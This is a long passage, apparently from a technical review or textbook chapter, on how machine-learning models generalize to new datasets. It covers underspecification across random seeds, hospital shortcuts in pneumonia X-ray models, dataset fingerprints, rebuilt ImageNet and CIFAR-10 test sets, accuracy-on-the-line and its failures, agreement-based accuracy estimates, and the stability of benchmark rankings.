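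In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. They trained 100 copies of it further on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the starting values of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

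MNLI's test labels are private, so the researchers used its development set, which has 9,815 examples not used in training. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples.

The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on shared words. In MNLI, when the second sentence of a pair reuses the words of the first, it usually follows from the first. HANS includes pairs where it doesn't, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, which swap the subject and object, the 100 copies scored from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. On another type of pair, with phrases like "the judge behind the manager", they scored from 4% to 76%.

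Both mechanisms seem to be at work here. The average on the swaps was only 19%, so most copies had learned to rely on shared words, and the training data must have favoured that shortcut. The preference was weak enough on the swaps for the seed to make a large difference, but not on passive sentences. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", and none of the 100 copies got more than 4% of such pairs right. Training more copies to find a good one would have been pointless for passives. It might have worked for the swaps if the team had HANS to choose with, since the MNLI scores would have been little help.

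### Stress tests across random seeds

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in images, medicine and text. They trained copies of a model with different random seeds, confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal, and ran all the copies on a stress test, a test set built to check a particular behaviour.

The image experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, each trained on ImageNet. They also used 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, with each copy trained further on ImageNet. The stress tests included ImageNet-C, which is ImageNet's own test images with artificial damage, and ObjectNet, a collection of photos of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation across copies.

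| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Scores on pixelated images had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across copies of ResNet-50, so two copies could easily differ by five points on those images while scoring almost the same on ImageNet. The ImageNet scores didn't help to pick the better copy, since their correlation with the scores on damaged images was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

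The medical results are less dramatic. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photos from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the copies were about equally well calibrated on the four familiar camera types, but how closely their predicted risks matched actual disease rates clearly differed on the new one. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied in accuracy on particular skin types. For one type the variation was probably real (p = 0.03), but for another it could easily have been chance (p = 0.29).

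One hundred language models all scored between 96.0% and 96.5% at working out whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers then tested the models for gender stereotypes by measuring how strongly each model's tendency to link "she" or "he" with an occupation correlated with the actual share of women in it. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had little to do with the model's accuracy. A model could therefore do the task well without relying heavily on the stereotypes.

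### How much of the variation is noise?

Two training runs of the same network can get different test scores without one producing a better model. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photos in ten classes. The average accuracy was 94.4%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. But when Jordan split the test set in two, the runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so their higher scores on the first half were mostly luck with those particular images.

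Jordan also worked out how much of the variation was due to chance. Each test image was misclassified in some fraction of the 60,000 runs. If a network's mistakes on different images were independent, those fractions would give accuracy a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The actual standard deviation was 0.149 points. Only the small excess reflects real differences between networks, and it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03 points in their true error rates.

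This is a good reason to distrust any study that reports only the spread across seeds, but it doesn't invalidate the stress tests. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and found real differences between them, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points on the original distribution, 0.07 on the version that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, 0.18 on ObjectNet and 0.26 on a set of sketches. D'Amour and colleagues also checked for noise, and their copies differed on ObjectNet by more than randomly scattered errors would explain. The differences of 66 points between copies of BERT are far too large to explain by chance.

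ResNet-50 scores 50 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet (the two sets don't cover all the same classes), while copies of it trained with different random seeds differ from one another on ObjectNet by a fraction of a point. Nearly all of the drop is common to every copy, so the choice of seed explains almost none of it. D'Amour and colleagues call changing the seed a conservative test, because copies trained in the same way may represent only a few of the models that would score equally well on the held-out test. How much underspecification contributes to the ObjectNet drop therefore remains unknown.

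### Pneumonia detection in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case similar to the "PORTABLE" example. The researchers gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans, but in only 1.2% of the NIH scans and 1.0% of the Indiana scans.

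Such a large difference has ordinary causes. Most of the Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai scans also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

The researchers trained one network on NIH scans, one on Mount Sinai scans and one on both. They kept each patient's scans in one part of the split and used the Indiana scans only for testing. The table shows the AUC of each network.

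| Training data | NIH test set | Mount Sinai test set | Both test sets pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did significantly worse on the other's scans than on their own. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but this is weak evidence that their performance stayed the same, because Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia. The 95% interval for the NIH network there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is consistent with a large drop or a small improvement.

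The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two parts separately. The pooled score is higher because of the pairs that AUC compares, each made up of one scan that shows pneumonia and one that doesn't. In the pooled set, roughly three-quarters of these pairs match a Mount Sinai scan that shows pneumonia with an NIH scan that doesn't. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly by identifying which hospital each scan came from, without detecting any signs of pneumonia. When Zech and colleagues ranked scans only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.861.

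A network can easily identify the source of a scan from the image. When the researchers trained one to do this, it was right for 99.95% of the NIH test scans, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most parts of the image contained clues. When the researchers divided each scan into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify an NIH scan with at least 95% confidence.

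To test whether the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a shortcut, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Each set had 5% pneumonia overall, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network trained on that set scored 0.739 on held-out scans and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Reversing the two rates gave 0.849 and 0.683. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on the held-out test and the worse it tended to do in Indiana, as we would expect if it used the hospital as a shortcut.

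Combining the two hospitals' data may well have made the network better, even though the held-out score greatly exaggerated how good it was. Of the three original networks, the one trained on both hospitals scored highest in Indiana, although the intervals overlap.

Using data from only one hospital would not have removed the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish inpatient scans from emergency department scans without error in 6,254 test scans, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatient scans (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours and distinctive text about the portable scanner. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

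### Recognising a dataset from one example

Data from sources other than hospitals can also carry traces of its origin. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) invented a game called "Name That Dataset", in which the player sees an image and has to say which dataset it comes from. They used twelve datasets that were popular in research at the time, including ImageNet, PASCAL 2007 and Caltech 101. A simple classifier scored well above the 8% expected from guessing.

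Researchers responded by building much larger and more varied datasets, but a network can still tell some of them apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of these: YFCC, which has 100 million photos from the website Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which hold captioned images from across the web. Their network matched 84.7% of new images to the right dataset, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

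If the three datasets were random draws from one distribution, no classifier could do better than guessing on new images. Liu and He confirmed this by randomly dividing a single dataset into three. If there weren't too many training images, a network could memorise which part each one belonged to, but it was right only about 33% of the time on new images.

Researchers disagree about what the networks pick up on. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and distorted the colours, and accuracy stayed above 75%. They concluded that the networks were using more than technical traces such as compression. *What Are We Really Measuring?* argues that they overlooked a trace that survives these changes. The datasets contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them all to a standard size leaves faint patterns that depend on the original size.

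There is strong evidence that a network can use the traces left by resizing to tell which dataset an image came from. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) generated meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and gave 1,000 of them to a network trained to identify an image's dataset. It assigned 808 to DataComp. When they shrank every real image to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged it again to blur the traces, a newly trained network's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 70.9%. A network that saw only the distortion caused by resizing, with the picture itself subtracted, scored 88.5%.

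Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure differences in content alone. They sorted the images into three groups by what they showed, using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, but not the dataset names. The groups matched the datasets for only 47% of images. Two collections can contain different proportions of landscapes and product photos without falling into separate groups, so this result is too weak to support their conclusion that the datasets' content hardly differs. A simple classifier that did learn from the dataset names, using the same DINOv2 features, reached 66.9% accuracy, although some of that might come from traces of resizing. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) also suggests that the content differs. It reduced images to representations such as the outlines of objects or the boxes around them, and networks could almost always still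 identify the dataset accurately.

A model can use either kind of difference as a shortcut. For a team trying to remove the shortcut, however, processing every image in the same way is much easier than making two collections show the same things.

Web text datasets also have signatures that a model can detect. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) used C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, three collections for training language models. All three come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and their creators filtered out duplicates and poor text in similar ways. A small language model still identified the right collection for 74.8% of new passages. When the choice was only between C4 and FineWeb, the model was right about 88% of the time, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63%.

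No single feature accounted for all of the classifier's accuracy on C4 and FineWeb. Removing line breaks, lists and similar formatting reduced it from 87.4% to 72.4%, so layout explains part of it. Wording seems to matter less, since accuracy was still 83.2% after Mansour and Heckel had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every passage sentence by sentence.

A source's signature becomes a shortcut when the labels are unevenly spread across sources, as with the two hospitals. The same happens with classifiers of malicious prompts when the malicious and harmless examples come from different datasets. A signature that every example in a dataset shares can't work as a shortcut in that dataset, because it doesn't separate one label from another.

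Even a model that hasn't learned a shortcut tends to do worse on another dataset. Mansour and Heckel trained a small language model on each of several text collections and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On every collection, the model trained on that collection did best, but the size of its lead depended on which collection the other model was trained on and which it was tested on. On C4, the model trained on RefinedWeb had a perplexity of 34.2, not much worse than the 30.5 of the model trained on C4. The gap was larger on RefinedWeb, where the C4 model had a perplexity of 46.1 and the RefinedWeb model had 35.1. Theorists bound the change in risk between two datasets using how easily a classifier can tell them apart, but that measure is the same in both directions, so it can't be used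 to predict which dataset would be better to train on.

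## Whether scores and rankings carry over to other datasets

A second hospital is a demanding test because its patients, machines and labelling practices can all differ from the first hospital's. A milder test is to score existing models on a new dataset built by the same procedure as the original. Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and every model they tested was less accurate on the new dataset than on the original test set.

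### Rebuilding two benchmarks

The creators of CIFAR-10 had taken its small photos from a much larger collection, Tiny Images, and paid students to check the labels. Recht and colleagues went back to Tiny Images and matched the original mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team then checked the labels, following the original instructions. This produced 2,000 new test images.

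For ImageNet, the team searched the photo website Flickr again, following the original procedure and using only photos uploaded in a similar period. Like ImageNet's creators, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 photos with the definition of one class and selected the photos that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each photo, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. An ordinary photo of a throne might get 100%, and one where the throne is hard to make out might get 60%.

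The grids also contained some original ImageNet photos, so the team could estimate how selection frequencies were spread within each original class. They picked ten new photos per class to match that spread, for a total of 10,000.

| Model | Original test set | Rebuilt test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
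| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

With this many test images, chance can't explain drops of this size. Recht and colleagues also used a more lenient score, which counts a model as right if the correct label is among its top five guesses. By that measure, the best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

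The order of the models hardly changed, though. AlexNet ranked 64th on both versions of ImageNet. The best model on the original came third on the new version, but it and the model that overtook it from fourth place both scored 72.2% after rounding.

### What the slopes say about adaptivity

The new accuracies were so regular that a straight line predicts them well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

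ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

On CIFAR-10, a model that scores 90% on the old test set should score about 79% on the new one, and a model that scores 95% should score about 88%, so a lead of 5 points grows to more than 8.

Recht and colleagues used this to separate two explanations for the drops, adaptivity and a distribution gap. Researchers had developed models against the same public test images for almost a decade, and later models had been through more rounds of tuning. If the tuning had mostly fitted quirks of those images, the later gains would shrink on new images, making the slope less than 1. Both slopes were above 1, with 95% intervals of 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet.

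This doesn't rule out every kind of adaptivity, because the slope would not change if reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount. Testing for that would require new images from exactly the original distribution, and nobody had set any aside.

The team also found direct evidence that small choices in collecting the data matter. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr photos, with stricter rules about how often workers had selected a photo. On photos that at least 70% of workers had selected, the average drop was 3.2 points instead of 11.8. On the ten most often selected photos in each class, the models did 2.1 points better than on the original test set. Average accuracy varied by 14 points across the three new sets, although all had correct labels. The best and worst neural networks developed after AlexNet differ by about as much.

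### Were the new ImageNet photos harder?

The main rebuilt set was meant to match the original in selection frequency, so its photos should have been about equally easy to recognise. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed that they were not, because of an easily made mistake in the matching.

They explain it with two piles of coins. Every coin in the first pile is rigged to land heads, and every coin in the second is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and tries to match the piles by keeping only the fair coins that landed heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will do this. The fair coins that were kept have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will average five heads on the next ten flips.

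Selection frequencies based on about ten workers are noisy in the same way. Most photos from a Flickr search are poor examples of their class, while ImageNet's had already passed a filter. If a Flickr photo and an ImageNet photo both score 75%, the Flickr photo is more likely to have scored that high by chance. Engstrom and colleagues show that, in a simplified model of the process, the "matched" set behaves like a mixture of ImageNet-quality photos and unfiltered Flickr photos. With ten workers per photo and one plausible choice of the model's other settings, about 29% of the mixture is unfiltered.

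They then collected new judgements from 40 workers per photo. The original photos averaged 85.2% and the rebuilt set 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Both averages were probably higher because the workers were better screened, but the original photos now also scored above the rebuilt set, as the coin argument predicts. The original team's data also fit this prediction. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five workers per photo, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

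Correcting for the difference in selection frequency reduces the average ImageNet drop from 11.7 points (±1.0) to 3.6 (±1.5). The result depends on the statistical method, and a simpler one left a drop of 4.6 points. Some of the remaining drop may also be bias, since the calculation doesn't account for some workers being pickier than others. The corrected slope is 1.01 (±0.09), so it no longer shows later models gaining more on the new test set than on the original, but it still shows no diminishing returns.

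The reply changes the explanation for the drop, but the models still scored 72% or less on those 10,000 correctly labelled photos. A careful team had tried to copy a dataset, and a slight error in choosing the photos lowered the models' accuracy by about eight points. A team collecting data at another hospital would not be trying to make a copy, so its data could differ more.

### The case for rankings

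In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt makes the strongest case for the single test set. Hardt accepts that accuracies don't replicate from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but says that rankings do "to a surprising degree" and considers them the main scientific product of benchmarks. Researchers choosing the better of two designs don't need to know what either will score on other datasets.

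Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether scores and rankings carry over to *ImageNot*, a dataset they made as unlike ImageNet as they could. It is the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images in each, but shares none of its classes. The images come from LAION-5B, a collection of about 5 billion captioned images from the web. They used a language model to pick images whose captions were close to the dictionary definition of the class, and no human checked the labels. A network correctly identified which dataset an image came from 97% of the time.

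The researchers took nine network designs, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. The accuracies were much lower, about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in exactly the same order. The relative improvements also matched, with the best design right about one and a half times as often as AlexNet on both datasets.

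The researchers knew the expected order, so they could have kept adjusting a design's settings until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they gave every design the same tuning budget and fixed the rules in advance. The nine designs span a decade of progress, and neighbours in the ranking differ by an average of 3.5 points on ImageNet, so they are easier to rank than designs with closer scores. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same designs on the much smaller CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped. They also cite earlier work in which rankings did not carry over cleanly to some small, older datasets.

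A larger limit of ImageNot is that the researchers retrained every network on the new data, so they tested designs rather than finished models. A hospital could use the result to justify choosing a network design that did well elsewhere and training it on its own scans, but not to justify installing a model that another hospital had already trained. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tested finished models on web images. They recreated ImageNet's classes by searching captions in LAION, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the new dataset. Its images were much more varied within each class than ImageNet's.

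Random label errors can lower models' scores without changing their order, which may explain why ImageNot's unchecked labels did so little harm to the ranking. Suppose a test has two classes and 20% of its labels are wrong at random. A model that is right 90% of the time will score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score 68%. Both scores are far too low, but the better model still ranks higher. According to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary from Hardt's department at the institute, later theoretical work found that a benchmark with unreliable annotators ranks models best if it collects only one label per example. The labels saved can be used for more examples.

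The argument assumes that the mistakes are random. If labellers consistently prefer one of several reasonable answers, a model can gain points by learning their preference. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels that allowed an image to have more than one. It found a strong linear relationship between scores on the original and new labels for the weaker half of the models, but the relationship weakened among the best. Several models agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. For such models, a further gain on the original labels may have little to do with recognising objects.

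Rankings can also depend on the kind of image. *LOVM* (2023) examined how to choose among models that connect images with text without labelled examples of the new task. Ranking the models by ImageNet accuracy gives the same order for every task, so it missed changes in order from one dataset to another.

### Accuracy on the line

If models keep their ranking on a new dataset, a team can at least use its old test set to pick the best one. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how often this works, using more than 3,000 trained models. For each pair of datasets, the paper plotted every model's accuracy on the original dataset against its accuracy on the new one.

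On many pairs the points fell almost exactly on a line, and the rebuilt test sets gave some of the closest fits. A line accounted for 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and 99.6% among 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet. Newer designs such as vision transformers followed the same trend as earlier networks, so their gains on the old images carried over to the new ones, though they also scored lower on the new images. The fit was also close (98.4%) for satellite images, where the models were trained on images from 2002 to 2013 and the new test images dated from 2016 to 2018.

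Changing a network's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line but not off it. The theoretical bounds on the change in risk don't predict this, because they allow almost any change when the datasets are very different.

The lines are straightest when both axes use a probit scale. This scale replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors.

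Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple reason why this scale might work. Suppose each model has a skill s and each image a difficulty t, and the model gets the image right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ(z) is the area to the left of z under the bell curve. This is the same as adding a random error, drawn from that curve, to the difficulty and asking whether the total is below s. If the difficulties themselves follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation d, the total has mean m and variance d² + 1. The model's accuracy is therefore

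Φ((s − m) / sqrt(d² + 1))

The probit of this is the part in brackets, which increases linearly with s. This holds for both test sets, so plotting one probit against the other also gives a straight line. Making the new images harder raises m and lowers the line without changing the order of the models.

The probit scale also weakens the argument from the slope of 1.69. On that scale, the best CIFAR-10 model falls from 2.14 to 1.70 (98.4% to 95.5% accuracy), and the random-features model falls from 1.06 to 0.62 (85.6% to 73.1%). Both drops are about 0.45, although they are 2.9 and 12.5 points of accuracy. The better model seems to lose less mainly because accuracies are squeezed together near 100%.

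Miller and colleagues provide better evidence against adaptivity. They tested modern networks and old methods, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, on another rebuilt version of CIFAR-10. Few people would have spent years tuning the old methods to the original images. If such tuning had inflated the networks' original scores, then on a plot of new scores against original scores, the networks should fall below the line through the old methods, but they all follow the same line.

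**Why a line can survive a shift.** Miller and colleagues also worked out a case that shows what the line depends on. There are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and the examples of each scatter evenly around a centre, yμ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. If w is the list of weights and |w| is its length, the probit of the accuracy is

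(w · μ) / (σ|w|)

On the new dataset the centre moves from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives

new probit = (α/γ) × old probit + (β/(γσ)) × (w · Δ)/|w|

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second depends on how closely the weights line up with the direction of the shift. With thousands of features, a shift in a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowledge of it, so the second term is close to zero.

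The line holds in this example because the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If some of them rely on a shortcut that the shift breaks, the second term can be large for those classifiers and small for the rest.

### Where the line breaks

The clearest failure that Miller and colleagues found was on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. Models must detect whether a patch of tissue contains tumour, and the hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on images from their training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on images from a new one. With two classes of equal size, that ranges from chance level to no loss of accuracy.

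Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Starting from networks already trained on ImageNet did not restore the line either. Training on artificially altered copies of the images reduced the spread, but a good deal of it remained.

Simple noise can also weaken the linear relationship between models' scores on the original images and on the altered ones. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, a line explained only 44% of the variation between models. The figure rose to 93% when they made the noise in neighbouring pixels vary together, as neighbouring pixels tend to do in real photos. Scores can therefore be harder to predict under a shift that looks mild to a person.

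Prior training on other data sometimes moves models to a different line. Networks trained on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10 stayed on the usual CIFAR-10 line. But ImageNet networks that had never trained on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy between the original and the rebuilt images, which suggests that part of the drop comes from learning patterns specific to the original dataset. They still lost some accuracy, so the rebuilt images are probably harder as well. On wildlife photos from new camera locations, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different trend from networks trained only on wildlife photos.

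### Where the line reverses

A negative correlation is worse than a weak one for a team choosing a model, because the models with higher test scores would tend to do worse on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several datasets where models with higher in-distribution scores did worse out of distribution. They point out that many studies choose which models to report by their in-distribution score. Selecting models this way would discard the ones that do best on the new data, so the researchers would miss the negative correlation.

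Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, deliberately produced a reversal. They trained networks to classify handwritten MNIST digits as below 5 or not. They coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label, and mislabelled some of the training digits. They trained every network until it fitted all of its training labels, including the wrong ones. The new test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks that did better on the original distribution also did better on the new one when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on it when many were wrong.

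The correlation also reversed across more than 400 networks trained on satellite images. The region of the world partly predicted the label, and the researchers added label noise at a rate of 50%. The correlation reversed only when the networks had memorised the noisy labels. When training stopped earlier, or the network was too small to memorise everything, it stayed positive but was weaker than with clean labels.

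Sanyal and colleagues explain this through nuisance features, which are features of the input unrelated to the task. Nothing relevant in an image supports a wrong label, so a network has to give some weight to irrelevant details to fit it. On data from the same source, those details add only small errors that tend to cancel. A shift that moves many of the details in the same direction can make the errors add up and change the predicted class.

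More data from the same source doesn't necessarily improve accuracy on new datasets. In the researchers' simulations, a larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels contained more wrong labels to memorise, so the network used more nuisance features. Its in-distribution accuracy rose while its accuracy on the new data fell. A noise rate of 50% is much higher than in most real datasets. But noisy labels and shortcuts often occur together in medicine, where a program may take the labels from radiologists' reports.

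### Do benchmarks that show the line test for shortcuts?

Reversals seem rare in the collections of datasets that researchers use to study distribution shift. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this reflects a flaw in the benchmarks and doesn't show that shortcuts are seldom a serious problem. A shortcut only hurts a model's performance when its link with the label weakens or reverses in the new data, and they find that many popular benchmarks contain no such change.

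Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them and camels by the sand. If the cows in the new photos also stand on grass, the shortcut keeps working. The model that uses it most will do best on both sets, and plotting each model's score on the new photos against its score on the original test set will give a rising line. Testing whether a model recognises the animal itself would require photos of cows on sand.

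This would also explain why ordinary training often does at least as well as methods designed to resist shortcuts on many of these benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues think this happens because resisting shortcuts doesn't raise scores on them. The argument is a convincing warning about what a rising line proves, but a team that expects the same kind of shift as the benchmark contains can still use the line to choose a model.

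A second problem is averaging. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rising line for a whole dataset can hide groups of examples for which that trend does not hold. Suppose 90% of the scans at a new hospital are of adults and 10% are of children. Model B scores higher than model A at the old hospital, and at the new one they score as follows.

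| | Adults | Children | All new scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 70% | 83.5% |
| Model B | 92% | 50% | 87.8% |

The average says that the better model at the old hospital is also the better one here. For children it is 20 points worse.

The researchers built OODSelect, a method that searches for such groups, and found them in widely used benchmarks. A search through a large dataset can always turn up some set of examples that happens to break a trend, but the examples in these groups had something recognisable in common, so the finding is more than a coincidence. A team that already knows which groups matter, such as children or patients on a particular ward, can check them separately without a search.

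### Estimating accuracy without labels

To find out whether a line holds, a team needs labels from the new source, and with enough labels it could measure the accuracy directly. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) avoided the need for these labels by measuring how often two networks give the same answer, rather than how often a network is right.

They calculated this agreement for many pairs of networks, on the original source and on the new one, and plotted the pairs on probit axes. The agreements lay on a line when the accuracies did, with nearly the same slope and intercept, and were scattered when the accuracies were scattered.

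To use this, a hospital could train a set of networks on its own scans and run them all on unlabelled scans from the second hospital. It would then plot how often each pair of networks agrees at each hospital, check that the points lie close to a line, and fit the line. Suppose the slope is 0.9 and the intercept is −0.2. The model from earlier is right on 89.5% of the home scans, a probit of 1.25. Its predicted probit at the second hospital is 0.9 × 1.25 − 0.2 = 0.93, an accuracy of about 82%.

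Baek and colleagues also developed a more precise version that uses each network's agreements with the others. The table shows how well the two lines matched and how far that version's estimates were from the true accuracy on average.

| New data | Fit of the accuracy line (R²) | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.1 |
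| CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt version | 0.999 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 3.9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 2.1 |
| Later satellite images | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Wildlife photos, new cameras | 0.738 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 5.0 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.263 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 5.5 |

An average error of 1 or 2 points is good enough for many decisions. The errors on the last two datasets are larger, but the team would have had a warning, because the agreements there don't lie on a line either. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreements fit a line almost perfectly, but the line's slope is noticeably different from that of the accuracy line, so a good fit doesn't guarantee an error below 2 points.

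The method needs labelled data from the original source and at least three networks, which can be copies of one network saved at different stages of its training. Such copies gave average errors of 2.2 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on the rebuilt ImageNet. The method is limited to neural networks because the accuracy and agreement lines have different slopes for other methods, such as random forests. Baek and colleagues don't know why neural networks are different.

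Agreement between the networks cannot detect a pure concept shift. If radiologists at the second hospital label the same scans differently, the networks' true accuracy changes, but their answers don't, so the estimate stays the same. Detecting the shift requires labels from the second hospital.

### General-purpose language models

Most of the evidence for stable rankings comes from image classifiers that learned one task from one known training set. Hardt warns in an essay that this stability does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks to rank language models.

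One reason is that developers train these models on different and mostly unknown text. A weaker model may have seen more material that resembles the test. Hardt proposes training every model further on the same examples of the task before scoring it, so that all are equally prepared. Xiao and Cheng found that contamination rarely changed the order of the models they studied, but their rankings are weak evidence of whether models keep their order on a different kind of task.

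The other reason is how benchmarks combine tasks. Suppose a benchmark has five tasks and gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each task. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, so A leads 3 points to 2. Now someone adds a weak model, C. It comes last on the three tasks that A wins, but finishes between B and A on the other two. A now has 6 points, B has 7 and C has 2. B has taken first place although neither A nor B has changed.

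Averaging the scores instead of counting wins would avoid this reversal, but the result would then depend on how widely scores vary on each task. Hardt compares the problem to designing a voting system, where no rule has every property that people want. The more diverse the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking is to changes that should be irrelevant.

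## What one dataset can say about the next one

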